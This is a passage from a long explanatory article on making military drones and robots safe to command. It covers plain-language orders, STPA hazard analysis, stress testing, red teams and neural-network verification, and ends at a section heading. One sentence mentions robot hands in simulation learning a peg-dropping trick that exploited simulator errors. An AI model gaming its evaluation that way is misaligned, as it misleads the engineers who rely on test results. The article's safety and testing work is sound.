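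These experiments score whether a robot completes the task, not whether it asks what the user meant, so a robot that stopped to ask "which bottle?" would fail. Watts and Cui set aside eight of the 23 significant sets of wordings for π0.5 because a word such as "bottle" could refer to several objects in the scene. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of phrasing, but these cases most resemble an order that mentions "the bridge" in a valley with two bridges.

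### The case for plain language

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at the launch, wants commanders to direct machines the way they already direct people. In DIU's announcement, he contrasted this with "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Officers spend years learning to give clear orders, and a common language would save them from learning a new interface for every type of drone. One person also can't steer 20 vehicles by hand. With language, commanders can set conditions that a menu's designer never thought of, such as waiting for a convoy.

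Menus and buttons have their own risks. A slip of the finger triggered the drone boat accident of June 2025. Nobody speaks a whole sentence by accident, although a microphone could pick up one meant for someone else.

These advantages are plausible, particularly for moving unarmed vehicles, where a misread order usually only wastes time. The contest's results have not been published, so the size of the advantages is unknown. The time saved also shrinks if somebody has to check how the software interpreted each order.

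### Restricted vocabularies

One remedy is to restrict orders to a fixed list of words, each with a single meaning. For example, "hold" might mean only "circle and watch", while "defend" would be a different command that needs separate authority.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from Watts and Cui, who scored thousands of wordings and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Another model then used these rules to rewrite each instruction before the robot started. The success rate on 12 tasks not used to make the rules rose by 16 to 27 per cent in relative terms, with no change to the robot model.

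The best words were not always the obvious ones. π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but in only 6 per cent of runs with "turn on the stove". With an older model, adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised the success rate by 61 percentage points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. Engineers could not have written a reliable word list from common sense. They would have to derive it from tests on the actual machine, and probably repeat those tests after retraining.

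*CoBoVLA* builds the restriction into the model by passing each instruction through a limited set of internal codes. Its success rate fell from 91.4 per cent on standard instructions to 81.1 per cent on paraphrases, the smallest drop in its comparison. However, its developers ran each paraphrase only once, while the other results averaged five runs. Several competing models also do better on the standard wording.

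A fixed vocabulary is less convenient than ordinary language, and people under fire may forget the set terms. It also doesn't help when the words are clear but their effect has changed. The Patriot order "Bring your launchers to ready" was short and familiar, but it still led to the loss of an F/A-18.

### Reading the order back and showing it on a map

Pilots repeat clearances to air traffic controllers so that either side can catch a mistake. A machine that repeats the commander's words shows that it recognised the speech, but not that it understood the order, and a bare acknowledgement doesn't even show that it recognised the words correctly. In a fictional scene in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, an underwater drone acknowledges an authorised order and then arms its warhead without first restating the target.

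A useful read-back would restate the completed form, for example, "Circle within 500 metres north of the road bridge. Weapons off. Leave when the last lorry is off the bridge." Ordinary code should produce it from the same form that goes to the drones. If a language model summarises the conversation instead, the summary could be right while the form is wrong. With a vision-language-action model, even an accurate read-back may not help much, since the paraphrase experiments suggest that the language part can interpret the task correctly while the movements go wrong.

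Operators can also miss mistakes when the system reads an order back to them. Human approval did not prevent the Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, and an operator who has heard 50 correct read-backs will probably pay less attention to the next one. Designers could have the software ask questions only about parts of an order where a mistake would be serious. If the software has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the wrong bridge, and that would leave the convoy uncovered for 20 minutes, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute of cover, so a ten-second question is worth asking. This calculation is only useful if the 5 per cent is accurate, and the confidence scores from the Air Force's experimental target recogniser were far too high.

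A commander who sees the wrong area shaded on a map, such as one beside a railway bridge, will notice the mistake faster than by listening to coordinates. But the shading doesn't show when the drones will leave or whether they may fire, so an operator who relies on the map alone could approve the right place without noticing that the drones have the wrong permission. It therefore makes sense to confirm the area on a map, and the timing and use of force with a short read-back. Both checks take time, and they need a working radio link if the order changes in flight.

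## How can dangerous commands be identified at the design stage?

Hazard analysis lets engineers look for dangerous commands by working through the design on paper, whereas a read-back or a map can only catch a bad order after someone has given it. In most of the older methods, engineers look for parts that could break, but in a newer one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they go through the commands themselves.

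### Looking for parts that could break

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list every component, each way it could fail, and what that failure would do to the rest of the system. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, commonly from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores. On a drone boat, a jammed rudder might get 8 × 3 × 2 = 48, while a radio that silently drops messages might get 6 × 5 × 7 = 210, so the team would deal with the radio first.

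Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The analyst starts with an accident, such as a drone boat driving off while under tow, and works down to the events that could cause it. The analyst then breaks those events into smaller ones, joined by AND if all of them must happen and by OR if one is enough. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of events that lead to the accident.

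Suppose the boat drives off only if its safety lock opens and its autonomy mode comes on. If the first happens by mistake on one tow in 1,000 and the second on one in 100, multiplying them in a fault tree gives a chance of one in 100,000. But this assumes the two events are independent. If a single message can cause both, as may have happened in the accident of June 2025, the risk is the chance of that message being sent. If that chance is one in 1,000, the risk is a hundred times higher than the fault tree's figure.

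### The Pentagon's levels of software control

The US military's general standard for this work is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version, but the details here come from the 2012 text. For most hazards, a team rates severity and probability, then looks up the resulting risk level in a grid. The top severity category, "catastrophic", covers any mishap that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more.

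For software, teams using the standard assess how much control the software has instead of how likely it is to fail, because past records can't show how often a program written for one particular system will fail. The table shows the minimum checks when the worst outcome is catastrophic.

| Level | Role of the software | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no reliable way for anyone or anything to step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
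| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in | The same as level 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant safeguards | The same, without the analysis of code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decision, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
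| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

The drone boat of June 2025 would probably belong at level 1 or 2, which require the same checks. Other cases are harder to place, such as a weapon whose operator approves each shot. Level 3 requires independent safeguards, and an operator's approval may not provide one. The crew's approval did not when a Patriot shot down the Tornado. A programme short of time has an incentive to choose the more lenient level.

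The checks are also better suited to ordinary software than to learned components, because an engineer can read all of a learned component's code and still not know how it will behave.

A programme can also go ahead without the checks. If the team skips the level 1 checks, it has to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

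### Accidents in which nothing broke

A part-by-part search works if each part behaves in the whole system as it does on its own. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects accidents in which this was not true. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA largely to deal with such cases.

In one of the handbook's stories, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The handbook doesn't say when or where this happened, so the story is hard to check.

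Their account of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, follows the same pattern. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements didn't mention these false signals, so the software took them for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

A failure modes table for the Navy aircraft would have rows for a missile that doesn't fire or fires late. It would probably have no row for software that picks a better-placed missile, because the designers intended that. A careful analyst could still have found the problem, since a fault tree can include a mistimed command and *MIL-STD-882E* tells teams to assess hazards in every mode of the system. But the older methods don't require analysts to go through the commands one by one.

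### How STPA works

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury or damage to a vessel. It then lists the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. For example, a boat moving under its own power while attached to another vessel is a hazard, while a radio failure is only a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a longer list. The team also turns each hazard into a constraint, such as that the boat must not move under its own power while attached.

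Next, the team draws who controls what, with commands as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. For the towed drone, the operator on the dock commands the autonomy software, which commands the engine and rudder. The drone's position and mode come back up as feedback. The towboat captain can see and feel what the drone is doing but can't command it, so no arrow runs from him to the drone. According to the handbook, such a drawing can expose flaws like this one, where feedback reaches someone who can't act on it.

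The team then takes each command and asks four questions about it:

1. Could harm follow if nobody gives the command?
2. Could harm follow if somebody gives it?
3. Could harm follow if it comes too early, too late or out of order?
4. Could harm follow if it stops too soon or continues too long?

Analysts have to specify the circumstances in which each command is dangerous. "Enable autonomy", for example, is harmless in open water, and designers would have left it out if it were dangerous everywhere. Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete. If so, every dangerous command fits one of them, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances themselves.

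Finally, the team asks what could cause each dangerous case. A person or program might give the wrong command because of a fault, a bad procedure or a mistaken belief about what the system is doing. A correct command might also get lost on the way, or the machine might act on a command that nobody sent. The team also asks how an enemy could deliberately cause any of these failures.

### "Enable autonomy" on a towed boat

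The table applies the four questions to "enable autonomy", the command at the centre of the June 2025 accident. It treats the command as a permission that lasts until someone withdraws it, because the fourth question doesn't apply to a command with no duration. The entries are invented, except for the case of autonomy turning on during a tow.

| Question | Dangerous case | How it could come about | Design requirement |
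|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The crew has cast off the tow line, but autonomy never comes on and the boat drifts towards other vessels. | A wrong setting makes the boat reject the message. | The crew casts off only where the boat has room to drift, with a towboat standing by. |
| Given | Autonomy comes on while the boat is still on its tow line. | An operator presses the wrong control or selects the wrong boat. | The boat refuses the command while a sensor on the tow hook detects a line. |
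| Given | Autonomy comes on in a marina, where the boat can't get 80 metres away from everything. | The operator uses a checklist written for open water. | The software takes control only if it can obey its distance rule, and otherwise leaves the engine in neutral. |
| Out of order | The boat stores an early "enable" message and acts on it when someone releases the lock. | Designers made the boat store messages in case the radio link dropped. | The boat discards any "enable" message that arrives while the lock is on. |
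| Continued too long | Autonomy is still on when a crew member reaches over to reattach the line. | The operator's screen shows an old status. | The towboat crew has its own stop control, and a light on the boat shows its mode. |
| Stopped too soon | Autonomy goes off at full speed in a busy channel. | The operator reacts to a false alarm. | The boat slows to a stop before the software gives up the steering. |

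The third column matters because a fix may deal with one cause but not another. An "Are you sure?" box would catch many slips of the finger, but it wouldn't help an operator who believes the boat is already at sea, because he would click "yes". *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, lists the usual human causes as poor feedback, a wrong idea of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions. A sensor on the tow hook would protect against all of them.

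The sensor can also fail. If it wrongly reports that a line is still attached, the boat won't start after the crew has cast off, which is the danger in the first row. The team therefore has to ask the same questions about each new requirement.

*MIL-STD-882E* ranks fixes in order of preference: removing the hazard through design, changing the design to reduce the risk, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. The Navy's physical button is a protective device, and its mode display is closest to a warning. A boat that discarded early messages, or rejected a distance rule it couldn't follow, would be safer by design.

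This analysis is much easier to write after the accident. In early 2025, a team preparing to test software in open water could easily have left the towboat out of its drawing. It would then probably have missed the danger even after asking the four questions.

The Navy had foreseen part of the problem, since the lock was meant to stop autonomy coming on too early. In STPA, analysts can't dismiss a dangerous command just because a safeguard exists. Here they would have had to ask how the lock might open at the wrong time, which might have led them to the message that opened it. Manson's account in Isegoria doesn't mention a hazard analysis, so it isn't clear whether a team looked for the danger and missed it or never looked.

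### Does STPA find more hazards?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they say, the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Such cases would be the most persuasive evidence, but their handbook gives no details and refers readers to workshop presentations. The claims also come from the method's inventor and one of her closest collaborators.

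In a controlled experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students, in three groups of seven, apply failure modes analysis, fault trees and STPA to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found more distinct software safety requirements with STPA. It also took them longer, which fits poorly with the handbook's claim about cost, although experienced analysts may be faster. There was no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use, but with so few people the experiment could have detected only a large one.

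This evidence is useful but limited. More requirements don't necessarily mean more safety, since by count ten trivial ones would beat three that prevent deaths. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also developed software to support STPA, so they had some stake in the results. STPA is probably the best of these methods for finding dangerous commands, because it makes analysts consider each one, but nobody has shown how large the advantage is in a real weapons programme.

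### Hundreds of scenarios and no probabilities

The amount of work grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a small system with five components and 20 commands. Asking four questions about each command can produce 80 dangerous cases, and four possible causes for each case make 320 scenarios. Partly because beginners get stuck on the causes, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for identifying them, which is also meant to help reviewers find gaps.

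By design, STPA doesn't show which of the 320 scenarios are likely. Its developers argue that software and people don't fail at a steady random rate as worn parts do, so a calculated probability can be badly misleading. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

That criticism of false precision is fair, but a programme with 320 scenarios and enough money for 50 fixes still has to choose which scenarios to address. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to, which doesn't help much with an armed drone, because a large share of the scenarios could end in a death. The control levels in *MIL-STD-882E* could provide a second ranking. A team might start with commands to software that nobody can override in time, then move to those that a person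 has to complete.

### Language models as assistants

Much of STPA is repetitive, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* argues that models can handle the large volume of material and make the analysis more consistent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the same idea to systems with learned components, partly because STPA takes much expert labour.

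A model could presumably draft the 80 dangerous cases in minutes and might suggest some that a tired team would miss. But it may well omit the towboat if the team's drawing does. Engineers could also mistake a long, plausible list for a finished job. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) examines the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the language model that performs the analysis.

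It is hard to test whether such a model finds hazards that people miss. A tester could give it the design of a system that later had an accident and see whether it predicts the cause, but the model's training text may include reports of that accident if the text is recent. For example, a warning generated today about a drone boat starting under tow might simply repeat reports of the June 2025 accident.

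### When the component has learned its behaviour

STPA assumes that analysts can list the commands a controller gives. But a learned drone controller sends a continuous stream of motor settings, and no part of it corresponds to a separate command such as "avoid the tree". *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Army, tries to solve this problem by dividing a simulated delivery flight through a forest into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. It then treats "avoid the obstacle" as if it were a command and asks the four questions about it.

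One answer was that the drone might turn away from a tree too weakly or too late. The team couldn't find the reasons by inspecting the controller, so it ran experiments with different winds and obstacles. With one tree, the drone succeeded in every run in still air, 95 per cent of runs at a wind speed of 4.5 metres a second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. In still air it also came closer to the tree than its 0.25-metre limit allowed, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

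Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second, among obstacles like those in training. That seems too confident. They appear to have flown 20 runs in each condition, so a 95 per cent success rate means one failure, which is consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.1 and 25 per cent. They also retrained the controller with wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but didn't report whether it did better.

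The experiment shows that the four questions can guide a search for failures in a learned component. It didn't include unusual orders, such as a new destination in the middle of a turn, though the same procedure could include them. It also relied on experts to divide up the flight. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations rather than causes, and that their search could miss rare failures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that people have recently also begun applying STPA to the most advanced AI systems, whose behaviour is even harder to list.

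Even when analysts can't predict what a learned controller will do, they can identify outputs that would be dangerous whatever the reason, such as full throttle with a line attached, and require the ordinary code around the controller to block them. This is harder for a target recogniser, because "rocket launcher" is correct for one picture and disastrously wrong for another, and ordinary code can't be used to distinguish the two.

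## How much can testing reveal?

Hazard analysis finds the dangerous commands that a team can work out on paper. Testing can also expose dangers that nobody predicted, and it provides most of the evidence about components such as target recognisers. But test results only hold for conditions like those the testers tried, and most unusual commands fall outside those conditions.

### What a clean record supports

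Suppose a drone fails on a fraction *p* of its missions, and each mission is independent. The chance of *n* missions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 missions without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Anduril defended its Altius drone by citing more than 2,000 flight hours. Even 2,000 failure-free hours would only support a rate below about one failure in 670 hours, at the same confidence level.

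Now suppose an unusual command comes up once in 1,000 missions and makes the drone fail half the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 random missions is (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. In most of these failure-free runs, the command would have come up and the drone would have handled it correctly each time, since the chance of the command never coming up is only 5 per cent.

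The testers could then truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if an enemy learned to send the command, or a new type of mission made it routine, the drone would fail on half its missions. Five trials of that command would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.5⁵), but it is hard to know which command to try.

Failure rates also depend heavily on the conditions that testers choose. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives official figures for ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them to climb or descend. For the same version of the software, the chance of a near mid-air collision was 0.017 per cent on a set of almost six million simulated encounters and 1.9 per cent, over 100 times higher, on another set of 100,000.

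The rule also assumes independent trials, so a hundred runs in one harbour on one calm afternoon provide much less evidence than a hundred runs spread over a year.

### Covering combinations of settings

If a drone has ten settings with five possible values each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one test a minute, trying them all would take more than 18 years. Combinatorial testing only has to cover every pair of values from two different settings. Ten settings form 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a few dozen are enough.

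The table illustrates the idea with a towed boat that has three settings of two values each. There are eight possible combinations, but these four tests include every pair of values from any two settings.

| Test | Autonomy mode | Tow line | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Attached | Calm |
| 2 | Off | Free | Rough |
| 3 | On | Attached | Rough |
| 4 | On | Free | Calm |

Test 3 would put the boat in roughly the situation of the June 2025 accident, even if nobody on the team had suspected that combining autonomy with a tow line was dangerous. But somebody would still have had to list the tow line as a setting.

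Tests that cover every pair of conditions can miss failures that need three at once. The Patriot that shot down the F/A-18 fired because it was in automatic mode, had a hostile track and had a ready launcher. If each of those conditions has two possible values, four tests can cover every pair of values but only four of the eight triples, so they might miss the one that led to the shootdown. Testers can cover every triple too, but that takes more tests, at least 125 for the ten-setting drone.

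IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* cites studies from 1999 to 2004 by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that one, two or at most three settings trigger most software faults. Testing pairs and triples of settings is therefore a good way to start, although the studies predate today's learned components. NIST advises testers to use fewer than about ten values per setting, but says that hundreds of settings are manageable. The method suits modes and switches better than speeds or positions, because a failure may occur between two of the chosen values. NIST has also published a way to measure what share of the combinations an existing set of tests covers, which a military buyer could apply to trials that a developer has already run.

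### Sending malformed messages

Programmers have long fed random inputs to software to see whether it crashes, which they call fuzzing. It works poorly on robots, which often need a long exchange of valid messages before they respond at all. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, get round this by altering messages inside a system that is already running:

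1. The testers write down the message formats and the safety rules, such as "the vehicle must not move while the emergency stop is on".
2. Their tool picks a field, such as speed, and a troublesome value for it from a prepared list. The list includes huge numbers, infinity and "not a number", the result a computer gives for zero divided by zero.
3. The tool swaps that value into live messages for a randomly chosen period and lets everything else through.
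4. Monitors record any crash, freeze or broken safety rule.
5. Where possible, the tool replays the run with fewer and fewer changes to find the smallest one that still causes the failure.

The team tested 17 systems in five years, including the planning software for an uncrewed naval vessel, and analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. Of these bugs, 42 per cent could be triggered by sending one bad value, once, in a single field.

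That seems to support NIST's finding that few settings matter, but many of these bugs also required the rest of the message to meet as many as 10 to 14 conditions, which normal traffic happened to satisfy. A test set built from scratch to cover pairs of settings would probably miss such a bug, whereas changing one value in real traffic can find it.

Some failures also depended on the state of the system. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared a negative speed with a positive limit, and −10 is less than 5. In another robot, the speed reading became "not a number". Testing whether that value exceeds a limit always gives false, so the software did not detect that the robot was over its limit, and the robot kept accelerating.

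Neither robot's software crashed, so a tester watching only for crashes would have passed them both. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, a defence-funded follow-up, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) found 27 bugs in an uncrewed ground vehicle platform, 22 of them only by checking safety rules. They also found that ArduPilot, a widely used open-source drone program, could let a drone exceed its speed limit in normal operation because the speed in each direction was within the limit but the combined speed was not. For example, a drone moving at 4 metres a second forwards and 4 sideways is travelling at about 5.7.

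Testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. Zizyte and colleagues told one developer that its robot's arm could hit the robot's body. The developer did not fix the bug, and the robot later damaged its gripper beyond repair.

These results come from the people who built the tool, and they could not publish results for each system because of confidentiality. They also had no data for comparing their method with ordinary testing. Still, the bugs are concrete, and several are mistakes any programmer could make.

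The operator's message in the June 2025 accident was valid, so testing with a list of bad values would not have exposed the danger. Testers also have to send ordinary commands in every mode and at awkward moments. For robots that take orders in everyday language, they need to test different wordings of the same order.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Some failures require a sequence of events, none of them strange by itself. Shi and colleagues' attacking program found such sequences for walking robots, but it was not designed to favour likely ones. Likelihood matters because testers can nearly always cause a disaster in a simulator by making enough things go wrong at once. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable path to a failure.

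The search program controls the chance events in the simulator, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. It runs the simulator many times and gives each run a score:

score = outcome + Σ log(probability of each chance event)

The outcome term is a bonus if the system fails. Otherwise, it is minus the distance by which the system avoided failure, so near misses score higher and guide the search towards failures. Adding the logarithms of the events' probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If one collision requires three events with a 10 per cent chance each, its probability is 0.001. If another requires two events with a 1 per cent chance each, its probability is 0.0001, so the first scores higher.

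Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them, where the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond to the first warning, so he began his climb from below the other aircraft. The software then reversed its advice, but too late.

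The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the encounters were likely to end badly and the search pushed them towards failure. In the other 82 per cent of encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. The team gave its findings to the developers, who were still working on the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) extends the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path.

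A military tester could let the search choose the operator's commands and their timing. The search would then need a probability for each mistake, and good figures for how often operators press the wrong button are probably rare. Probabilities are even less suitable for hostile commands, since an enemy may pick an unlikely sequence because nobody prepared for it. A search that looks for any failure, like Shi and colleagues', seems better for hostile commands.

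### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail, as an enemy or a careless user might. They can jam the radio, leave unexpected objects in the water or give contradictory orders. Unlike a search program, they aren't limited to what somebody has put in the simulator.

People are much worse than software at finding exact values and timings. Shi and colleagues' volunteers showed this, although they had only five minutes, while a professional team might have weeks and the system's manuals. It therefore makes sense to have people think of new situations and software search each one thoroughly.

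The 3/*n* rule does not apply to red teaming, because a team's attempts are not a random sample of missions. If 50 attacks fail, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked imagination, time or the independence to embarrass the programme.

### Proofs for small neural networks

Formal verification goes further than testing by either proving that software obeys a rule for every input in a given range or finding a counterexample, an input that breaks the rule. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system.

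ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in tables of about 2 gigabytes. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a version using neural networks needs only about 3 megabytes. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this compression introduced unsafe regions that the original table did not have, so the networks needed checking.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists their five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One rule to test might be that a network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is distant and moving away.

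Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once we know which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that we can check with ordinary algebra. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by calculating rough limits on the output and splitting the problem only where those limits are too loose.

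A network with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose its output is

*z* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 2)

for any *x* from 0 to 4, and we want to prove that *z* never exceeds 3. The first neuron can reach 4 and the second can be as low as 0, so the rough limit on *z* is 4, which proves nothing. We therefore split the range at 2. Below 2, the second neuron is at zero, so *z* = *x*, which is at most 2. Above 2, both neurons are on, and *z* = *x* − (*x* − 2) = 2. So *z* never exceeds 2, and we have proved the rule for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

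*Reluplex* (2017) introduced the method that first made this practical for ACAS Xu, although some early checks took days and others never finished. Tools are now far quicker: *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks, each limited to 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, proving that the rule held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Some desirable properties of ACAS Xu concern unnecessary turns, so not every counterexample is dangerous, but each one gives engineers an exact input to investigate.

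### How far the proofs scale

The field of neural network verification is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight participating teams, and 13 tools took part in 2026. But image-recognition networks are still difficult to verify. On a 2026 set of 60 hard checks, the best tool settled only 38, or 63 per cent. The networks classified tiny pictures, and the tools only had to determine whether changing each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range could alter the answer.

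Larger designs had to shrink to be usable. The competition's two vision transformers, a common type of modern image recogniser, had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. A version of YOLO, a popular object detector, used a much smaller network than the original and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The competition included one full-size network, with 138 million parameters, but some of the checks on that network involved changing a single pixel. The competition's language checks covered only a small classifier that received sentences already converted into 30 numbers, not the language model that converted them.

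Engineers may therefore be able to verify a small steering controller, but mostly not a drone's camera software. Faster computers alone won't make it possible to verify a target recogniser, because nobody can write "a rocket launcher" as a condition on pixels. Engineers can check that slight changes to a particular picture don't alter the recogniser's answer, but that doesn't show that the answer was right, or that it will be right for a picture taken from overhead.

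Even the ACAS Xu proofs cover only what the network advises at one moment, given its five inputs. They don't show that the sensors measured those inputs correctly, or that following the advice for 30 seconds avoids a collision.

The verification tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues warn that many tools calculate as if computers did exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases. A rounding error made the Patriot miss the Scud at Dhahran.

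### From the simulator to sea and air

Thousands of trials at sea would be slow and expensive, so most testing on that scale is done in simulators. A simulator can only reveal failures that its model of the world allows. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not have revealed a failure that depends on a noisy radar or a pilot who ignores the warning.

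Suppose a boat completes a million simulated missions and 300 real ones without a failure. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in a million in the simulator and 1 in 100 at sea. The team can claim the lower figure for the sea only by assuming that the simulator includes everything that matters, and 300 real missions can't establish that to better than about 1 in 100. Another million simulated missions would not lower the limit for the sea.

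Simulators are much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a search finds a command that capsizes the simulated boat, the team can cautiously try it at sea in a few runs. If the real boat stays upright, the runs have taken only an afternoon and the team has learned where the simulator is wrong.

Simulator errors that make a system look better than it is are more dangerous than those that make it look worse. One example is the peg-dropping trick that robot hands learned in simulation. To look for such errors, a team can give the same commands to the real and simulated boats and compare their turning circles and stopping distances. Each trial then provides more information than a pass or fail result would. The comparison should include fast, sharp turns, because a simulator that engineers adjusted to match gentle turns may be very inaccurate for sharp ones.

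*Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, 2026) notes that scripted scenarios and physical trials of ground vehicles may miss rare failures that occur only with a precise combination of inputs. The simulator can search for those combinations, and the sea trials can show how far to trust the simulator.

### When the software changes

A test result applies to one version of the software. About 5 per cent of the bugs that Hutchison and colleagues analysed needed no bad input to trigger them. Most of these were configuration errors, such as a program calling a software library in a format that a newer version no longer accepted. Retraining a learned component can change its behaviour less predictably, as the experiments with random seeds showed.

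Strictly, then, *n* goes back to zero after an update. If a team updates a drone every month and wants 3,000 clean missions for each version, it has to run 100 a day, which few programmes could do outside a simulator.

This is too strict for some changes to ordinary code. If engineers alter the colour of a warning light and can show that the steering software doesn't depend on it, the old steering tests are still good evidence. They can't isolate a change this way when they retrain a neural network, because training may adjust every connection.

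Testers can save effort by concentrating on what has changed. The team can automatically rerun every test that once exposed a fault, which programmers call regression testing. *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems*, Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's page on the malformed-message tool, lists this as one of the tool's uses. Lee and colleagues also developed a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side with the same chance events. The search earns a reward when it finds a case where one system fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, but it would work equally well for comparing last month's software with this month's.

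Formal proofs also stop applying when a network changes, but for a very small network they are quick to repeat. The competition's time limits allow at most six hours for all 186 ACAS Xu checks, so a team could rerun them all overnight after each retraining.

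## What can limit the harm once a system is in service?

Some dangerous commands will get past hazard analysis and testing, so engineers also build barriers that work while a system is running. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), design, testing and formal verification each provide useful evidence, but none alone can guarantee that a system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

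Suppose an operator orders an armed drone boat to patrol a bay at 15 metres a second and attack enemy speedboats. The order has to pass several barriers before the boat fires, and each one lets some mistakes through.

### From the radio to the gun

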